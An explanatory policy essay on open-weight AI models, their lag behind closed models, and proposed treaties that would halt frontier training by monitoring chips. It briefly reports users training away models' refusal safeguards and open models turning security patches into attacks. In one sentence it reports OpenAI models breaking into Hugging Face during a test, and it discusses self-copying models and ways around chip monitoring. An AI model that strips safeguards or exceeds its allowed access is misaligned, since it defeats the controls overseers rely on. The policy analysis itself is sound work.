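People who hold the weights can switch off any filter the developer supplied and undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, according to Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Users have altered thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models' hacking skills, as it reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

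People would also keep finding new uses for old models. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes how the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

People who hold a strong model's weights can also train a smaller model on its answers. This spreads the strong model's existing abilities to cheaper computers, with some loss of breadth. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, and for several smaller models trained on its answers. One with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3 per cent. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, still scored 83.9 per cent on the mathematics, but only 33.8 per cent on difficult science questions,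 where R1 scored 71.5 per cent.

### Why improving a model is harder than using it

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander says he thinks that people with a model's weights today "can use it but not improve upon it". He and others objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to share its work openly because they assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone who had one could become "their own frontier lab". Training turned out to need enormous computing power.

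Adapting a model to one job is fairly cheap, and a company with enough money can also raise the model's general ability. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, yet it did far better than K3 on the hacking test that Moonshot reported. K3's published weights evidently left a lot of room for improvement. But Moonshot knew exactly how it had made K3 and had the chips, engineers and data to continue.

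Users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can still train the published weights further on other data, so the missing recipe makes further development harder but does not prevent it.

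The shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has proposed an international halt, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone with a single server can therefore make full use of K3 but is nowhere near able to train its successor.

Few companies publish the strongest open models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranks Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo highest for general ability, followed by models from Tencent and InclusionAI. Governments could name all four developers in an order to stop, but all except Amazon are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most other capable open models, such as those of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also Chinese.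 An order would therefore need Beijing's support to reach most of the leading developers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If American companies alone stopped, open-weight developers would first have to catch up with the best models those companies had built. Researchers estimate how far behind they are by finding how long ago a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first performed as well as today's best open model.

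*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three months in general ability. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

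Most other measures give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks (standard tests), separating those with public questions from those with secret ones. Mozilla uses data on how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

| What the test measures | How far open models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
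| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Various abilities, public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
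| Various abilities, secret questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Part of the variation arises because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. The larger gap on secret questions is probably closer to what users would notice.

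How far open models lag also depends on the kind of task. In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises in particular hacking skills and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI gives the second result less weight because it is based on fewer tests, but it fits a common complaint that open models go off track on long tasks.

A gap measured in months also does not show how much two models differ in ability, since a few months of very fast progress can make a large difference. Closed models' hacking skills jumped in April 2026, and AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would soon make a similar jump. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. That judgement can be right even if GLM-5.2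 is only a few months behind them.

The trend is also uncertain. The gap in cyber ability has narrowed since AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's average gap in general ability grew from three months in October 2025 to four months the following May. Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, widening when a closed developer finds a new method and narrowing as others work out what it did. Open models took about eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in September 2024, but only five to six months to match the leading models of late 2025.

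None of these figures covers models that companies have trained but not released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days between Mythos and the release of Fable. Adding either delay to Raschka's 93 days would give a gap of roughly seven to ten months. This probably overstates the lead somewhat, because Moonshot also has to finish a model before it publishes one. But the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the frontier companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research and that their lead is probably growing.

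A halt on training would leave the companies' unreleased models on their computers. Anyone who stole the weights could immediately use models more capable than the released ones, so a government that ordered a halt would also need to make the companies guard the weights they already had.

### Would open models keep improving without closed ones to learn from?

Open-weight developers have kept up despite having much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways a poorer company could make up the difference, two of which depend on richer companies.

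People can copy ideas. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Other researchers can tell where to put their effort just from knowing that something works.

Another method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, whereas researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing a company needs several-fold, but by less than tenfold. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model must also learn from its own trial and error, and the company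 distilling it has to pay for that training.

The remaining way is to invent better methods. DeepSeek has done this repeatedly, and a shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for ways to use fewer of them. But Ho notes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more computing power, developed most of the biggest advances, including modern language models and reasoning. He doubts that poorer companies can invent better methods than they do.

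If the American companies stopped training but kept selling access, their rivals could continue distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the American ones, until they caught up and had nothing stronger to copy. If the companies also stopped selling access, distillation would end immediately. In both cases, a Chinese developer that kept training would probably match the best existing American models within about a year, then advance more slowly than the American companies would have if they had continued.

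A halt could instead bring open-model developers more money. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability. He has also observed in Interconnects that closed models keep opening up valuable new tasks, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". A halt limited to American companies would end that disadvantage. Customers who wanted the best available model would start paying Moonshot, which could spend the income on chips.

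### How long a small training run would take to catch up

A broader stop would also bind Moonshot and Amazon, and would forbid large training runs everywhere. Smaller runs would continue, some legally and some in secret, and researchers would keep making training more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a factor of about 6.

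Suppose the frontier model at the time of the stop took F operations to train, the largest run that anyone can still carry out uses C, and efficiency improves g-fold a year. After t years, C operations achieve as much as C × gᵗ did at the start. The small run matches the old frontier when C × gᵗ = F, which gives

t = ln(F ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

A reasonable round number for F is 10²⁶. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, and its estimates for several leading open models of 2025 are between 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴. If C is 10²³, the small run is a thousand times smaller than the frontier run. The table also covers a C ten times larger and a case where research goes at half speed, so a year's improvement takes two years.

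| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | C = 10²³ | C = 10²⁴ | C = 10²³, research at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

The choice of g affects the wait much more than the choice of C. Moving from the lowest estimate of g to the highest shortens the wait by nearly three-quarters, while a tenfold stricter limit on training lengthens it by only half.

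The calculation assumes that C stays constant. If hidden developers gathered enough chips for C to grow h-fold a year, the denominator would become ln(g) + ln(h). With sixfold annual efficiency gains and C doubling every year, the wait would fall from 3.9 years to 2.8. The formula also assumes that people doing small runs learn about every improvement, and that each improvement helps small runs as much as huge ones. The second assumption may not hold, because according to Ho's essay, some advances, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute as training runs grow.

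Matching the old frontier may also be the wrong target, since it only recreates a model that already existed when the stop began. The stop would last longer than the table suggests if the dangerous level is above that frontier. If the frontier was already dangerous, governments would have to keep lowering the limit from the first day.

A 2026 comparison suggests that catching up can be faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the operations OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, against GPT-5's 150. For that ratio of operations, the formula gives about seven months at g = 60 and 16 months at g = 6. The estimate for GPT-5 could be far off, which would change the result. Moonshot was also able to learn from closed models, and that help would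 run out under a general halt.

Research might slow a great deal during a long stop. AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, many of which test whether an idea still works at large scale, and a limit on training would rule out the largest of these. If efficiency improved sixfold in the first year and each later year's gain was the square root of the previous one, it would improve about 2.4-fold in the second year and 1.6-fold in the third. The total improvement would never exceed 36-fold, and a training run of 10²³ operations would never reach the old frontier. If the first year's gain were 60-fold instead, the same size of run would reach it in under three years.

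Barnett therefore thinks governments would also need to restrict some research for a halt to last more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, he writes, so it might be hard to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. He admits that compliance would be difficult to check, especially if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate or worked in classified laboratories. A ban on research would also be harder to justify to the public than a ban on giant training runs, since most of the research would look like ordinary computer science.

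### Scattered computers and longer running times

A developer could try to get around a limit on big computing centres by spreading one training run across many small ones. Barnett considers this distributed training one of the main ways somebody might build a dangerous model without using a monitored site. He discusses what governments could do if the methods improved enough, such as monitoring smaller clusters of chips, but he does not claim that the methods are good enough yet.

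Splitting a training run among many home computers does not reduce the computation it needs. A good home graphics card might perform 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them would need just over three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, even if they lost no time exchanging results over the internet, and in practice they would lose a lot. But a hundred cards could perform 10²³ operations in about four months. Scattered hobbyists are therefore unlikely to train a frontier model with today's methods, but a run of 10²³ operations would be very hard to detect.

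People can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer. Reasoning models already do this when they write out many intermediate steps before answering. AISI tested the effect with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could process up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 progressed about as efficiently as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, until GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

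People can therefore get more out of released weights during a halt by running them for longer, but in this test the gains stopped well before the end. The attempt cost only about $46, so money was not the limiting factor. Some tasks may benefit from far longer runs, in which case whoever has the most chips will get the most from the same weights. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required a great deal of computing, only large data centres could produce them, and governments might already be monitoring those.

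### Does a frontier stop need a ban on open weights?

danielms thinks that it does not. The post argues that the most urgent danger is recursive self-improvement, which Casar also wants to ban, and that stopping frontier development would prevent it. Current open models, by this account, are not intelligent enough to begin the process and cannot work independently for long enough. Smaller companies could not use them for it anyway, because research and training need too much computing power. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the point about computing power agrees with what Barnett and Epoch AI report.

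Alexander is neutral about banning open weights, partly for political reasons. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking and perhaps for small biological attacks, and he expects governments to react strongly when they do. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their influence for superintelligence, which he thinks would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond. He acknowledges that this is a gamble, because biological attacks are so rare that AI might go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous before anyone attempted one that could serve as a warning.

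He is also reassured by the closed models' lead, which he puts at about six months. He reasons that if closed models were safe and open ones were not, the closed ones could use that time to warn people and prepare defences. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, considers even 6 to 12 months too short. It quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* and expected that by the time a dangerous open model appeared, an "army of superintelligences" would be able to find and stop the terrorists using it. The essay argues that this would require worldwide surveillance, which no country could set up alone or quickly.

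A halt would remove that defence, because nobody would be building the stronger closed models that were supposed to provide it. If the halt also covered open-weight developers, their models would stop advancing, and defenders would have a fixed set of dangers to prepare for. Open models would catch up with the defenders' best tools and then overtake them if the halt exempted those developers. danielms's argument is therefore sound for the open models that exist now, but only if the halt also applies to Moonshot and its competitors once they reach the frontier.

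Barnett's strongest objection concerns models that can do AI research by themselves. Somebody with such a model could run many copies to search for more efficient training methods, which would make restrictions on human researchers much less effective. If this doubled the pace of improvement, the wait at sixfold yearly gains would fall from 3.9 years to 1.9. The distinction between using a model and improving it would then begin to disappear, because people could use the model to develop a better one.

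How far this could go on a modest number of chips is disputed. A model can propose a thousand ideas overnight, but somebody still has to test them, and the most valuable tests often need many chips. But closed models already speed up research considerably, according to METR's assessment of Anthropic, and open models have usually matched closed ones within a year. If that pattern holds, an open model with similar research skills could appear in 2027 unless its developer is stopped or decides not to publish it.

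The timing of a stop therefore matters. Barnett would let people keep running today's models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. But if, before the stop began, someone released a model that could automate AI research, governments would have to monitor the small clusters that can run it as well as the large ones that train its successors. He thinks that might be prohibitively difficult.

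## A stop aimed at chips: the proposed international agreement and its critics

If a halt binds only a few named companies, everyone else can carry on with downloaded models and their own chips. Some abolitionists therefore argue that governments should control the chips, whoever owns them. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a fifteen-article draft treaty based on this idea, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe the numbers in it as best guesses.

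They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers in other countries might need a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore starts with those two governments and tries to bring in all other governments. Its restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problems of controlling AI. This technically makes it a moratorium, though many abolitionists could support it.

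### Limits on training

The draft limits the computing used in training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
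| Over 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, over 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

The main limit is a tenth of the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill and a hundredth of California's. It would have outlawed the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because training methods keep getting more efficient.

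The United States and China would form an Executive Council and would both have to agree to any lasting change. If they disagreed, the existing limits would stay in force. A technical body could tighten the rules in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval.

### Finding and watching the chips

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data centre. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters would move them into shared buildings and could use them remotely.

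The time a cluster needs for a training run is roughly

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

An H100 might perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second under good conditions. For each cluster size, the table compares the time needed to reach the main limit with the draft's schedule for finding such clusters.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering the cluster |
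|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

If inspectors kept to this schedule, they would find most clusters shortly before the owners could finish a forbidden run. Huge data centres could finish sooner, but they are the easiest to see. The schedule conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments only 120 days to collect every covered cluster. The slower schedule seems more realistic. Officials would search for clusters using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

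New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the agreement, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries that hadn't joined. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to factories there too. Taiwan's disputed status might keep it from signing, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the proposal suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

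Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could let a data centre run old models but not train large new ones. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun some of the work the operator had declared. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Secure monitoring built into the chips might take two to five years to develop.

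### Research, inspections and force

Because training keeps getting more efficient, a limit on chips alone would eventually force governments to monitor home computers. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered computers, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

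Under the proposed agreement, governments would interview AI researchers and track where they work. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the proposal acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different approach to AI unnoticed.

Members would watch one another with satellites and spies and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and the draft makes no exception when a council member is the suspect. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Bernard Baruch saw the same danger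 in 1946, when he demanded that no country be able to veto punishment.

Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or bomb data centres, even in countries that had never joined. The draft requires such attacks to be proportionate and forbids using them to take territory. Members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

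### What happens to models already released

The draft concedes that stopping people from using models whose weights are already public is "not feasible" and does not attempt it. Instead, its limit of 10²³ operations on further training is meant to prevent major improvements to those models.

Under these rules, people could keep using Kimi K3, but Moonshot could not train a much larger successor. Users could still make modest changes without permission. 10²² operations are enough to train a 200-billion-weight model on about 8 billion tokens of new material, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is probably far more than anyone needs to remove a model's safeguards. The limit of 10²³ would also be hard to enforce on small clusters, because 16 unmonitored H100s could reach it in about ten weeks.

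The rule on clusters also restricts the use of very large models, because it counts memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold K3's 1,560 gigabytes of weights. Anyone running K3 entirely on AI chips would have to use a monitored site or compress the model by nearly a fifth, probably with some loss of quality. But the draft does not ask inspectors to judge what people do with old models, so a monitored data centre could run K3 for almost any purpose.

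### Why Barnett wants governments to act early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could leave governments unable to impose such a regime. He helped write the draft treaty, so his paper is not an independent test of it, but he is frank about what could go wrong.

| Group | What could go wrong | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production, or cannot trust their monitoring | None |
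| Limits on training | People learn to train across scattered computers, methods become more efficient, new approaches appear, or limits on research fail | More efficient methods and new approaches |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can run and copy itself without human help | All three |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies block restrictions, countries refuse inspection, nobody enforces the rules, or power becomes more dispersed | None |

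The five developments he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Governments can buy back or seize chips, and they can change their positions on inspections, though he expects some of those reversals to be difficult.

Even a developer who wanted to destroy a dangerous model could not prove that it was gone. Companies train frontier models on many chips, with copies of the weights on different machines, and save versions during training. An employee or a spy might also have taken a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and other countries would have good reason to doubt a promise that no copy remained.

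A released model would be even harder to contain, because anyone with a small cluster could run it. For a model that could spread by itself, Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme remedies, such as shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but even those might fail.

Barnett accepts that a dangerous future model could not be recalled once it was widely available, and he sees this as a reason for governments to act early and prevent its training. He does not expect a clear warning before it is too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or which model will be the first that can automate AI research.

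This reasoning does not make clear when a stop should begin. A cautious government could have used it to stop training in 2023, long before models reached their current capability. Barnett's immediate proposals are easier to defend because they would not halt AI development. He would have governments locate existing chips, require tamper-resistant location tracking in new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. He would also keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspection later. These measures would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI or enforce safety rules.

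His warning also applies to the treaty he helped write. The draft leaves inference largely unrestricted because models in August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. METR has since attributed faster progress at Anthropic largely to the use of AI in research. Governments adopting the draft now might first have to decide whether existing models were already too useful for such work.

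### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, published a less restrictive proposal, *AI 2040*. It describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it.

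Like the draft treaty, Plan A relies on knowing where the chips are. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would move chips to inspected "whitesites" and account for 98.5 per cent of them, using verification technology that is one or two years away. Each country's newest computers would be within the other's reach, so a government that broke the deal could lose its own.

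Plan A would allow much more development than the treaty. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Semafor. Axios' *First look* reports that several companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but slowly and openly, and outsiders could examine "everything but the model weights". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

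Plan A falls between abolition and reform. It would ban runaway self-improvement, but it is based on the expectation that people will eventually build superintelligence. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes it as an arms control deal under which research on making AI safe continues. An abolitionist could object that the plan sets a date for what it is supposed to guard against, and that ten years may not be enough. A reformist may think that governments would have to restructure a whole industry over a danger nobody has yet demonstrated.

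Critics also doubt that governments would accept the agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that counting chips does not settle which country ends up stronger. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which the US government would probably reject. The Chinese government would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Another essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan explains in detail how governments would see all computing but has no procedures for making decisions. The draft treaty does include such procedures, but they let either country block almost anything.

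### Refused inspections, hidden chips and the use of force

Inspection is the most obvious political obstacle, because armed forces and spy agencies have data centres that they do not want foreigners to enter. The draft would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less physical access, but it acknowledges that other members might find this unfair. Barnett points to a useful precedent: the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, although the last treaty of that kind has since expired.

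Hidden chips could defeat the agreement even if every country signed it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. By their figures, 1,000 of these chips in one place could reach the main limit in 12 days, and 10,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. The Chinese government would have little reason to declare smuggled chips unless the US government promised not to punish the buyers or take the chips back.

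Inspectors could therefore account for a high percentage of chips and still miss many. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the 1.5 per cent missing in Plan A would come to 150,000, enough for several frontier training runs if somebody could gather them in one place. But even 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, and according to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably locate a site of that size. AI chips also usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if inspectors controlled new production. Hidden chips would be most dangerous at the start, when they were still new and inspectors were still searching.

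The threat of force might deter a small country, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed one could start a war. Members' promises not to retaliate would not bind a country outside the agreement. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be willing to enforce the rules on others. The draft cites the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent. But Iran later said that war had made nuclear inspections impossible, so force can also end the access an agreement depends on.

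### Limits on research and speech

The research rules would forbid people to use, publish or teach prohibited methods. Much of this research is mathematics and ordinary computer code, so the US government would face the free-speech objections that Daniel Bernstein raised about encryption if it enforced the rules. The proposal calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that a limit on chips would fail without it. It cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that a single advance, the Transformer design, was worth about two years of ordinary progress in efficiency.

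Supporters of banning research on AI methods cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the appeals court could rule. A ban on AI research would also affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does, because the same methods improve translation, search and medical software. Governments could begin by cutting off public funding. That would avoid some of the legal problems, but companies could still fund the research themselves.

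### Control of computing and concentration of power

Other critics fear the people who would control the computers. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made this argument about proposals to license powerful models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). If only a few companies and officials could use the full version of a very powerful model, he wrote, everyone else would depend on the limited service they chose to offer. People who wanted power would steal the weights or take jobs at those companies and agencies, until a small group became stronger than any state. Howard favored sharing models openly and regulating their use, with safety checks for sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA.

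His objection is strong against a licensing system that lets a few companies build ever more powerful models in private. It applies less to the draft treaty, which would stop those companies from training such models too. Scher and colleagues argue that an unrestricted race is more likely to concentrate power, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. But the treaty would give two governments extraordinary authority over everyone else's computers. They could amend it alone, while other members could only suggest changes. A country such as India or France might see this as a way for the two leaders in AI to keep their lead.

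Howard also argued that limits on computing would fail because gamers around the world could link their computers and train a model together. Ten thousand good home graphics cards could in principle reach the treaty's main limit in about 12 days, though slow connections would make the training much slower, and recruiting thousands of gamers would attract attention. The draft treats computers networked for a shared task as one cluster, so such a project would be illegal without monitoring. But the police would find it much harder to shut down computers in ten thousand homes than in one data centre.

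Howard's main distinction, between developing a model and using it, has not held up well. He wrote that developing a model could not be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's models, including one that had never been released, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Howard could say that testing is a kind of use, but then a law would have to regulate what happens inside AI companies before release, which he wanted to avoid.

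Plan A raised the same fear in 2026. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another post on Alexander's blog, says several people called the plan a "global panopticon" or something similarly Orwellian. The post replies that tracking chips is meant to let the two governments cooperate without trusting each other. Tracking chips in data centres is not the same as reading people's messages, and under the draft treaty someone with one gaming computer would not have to register it. The worry would become more serious if training grew so efficient that governments wanted to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues say such monitoring would be wrong, and use this as an argument for restricting research instead.

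### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on training or agreed to let the other count its chips. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed safeguards for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September they met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

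The White House also said in September that the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A joint statement on "super intelligence" may therefore refer to chatbots or military software, and does not necessarily mean that the governments have discussed banning the systems abolitionists fear.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026)). The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after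 the talks mentioned this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

These promises resemble the early steps in the gradual route to a treaty that Scher and colleagues sketch. The route begins with joint declarations and secure lines of communication, then adds advance notice of big training runs, and only later sets binding limits. Washington and Beijing have started on the first two. They could stop there for years, since a channel for discussing incidents is useful to governments that intend to keep competing.

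The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the talks left the dispute unresolved. Under the draft treaty, members could normally buy chips from one another as long as inspectors tracked them. The United States instead tries to keep the best chips away from China, which gives Beijing a reason to build its own supply chain and to conceal how many chips it has.
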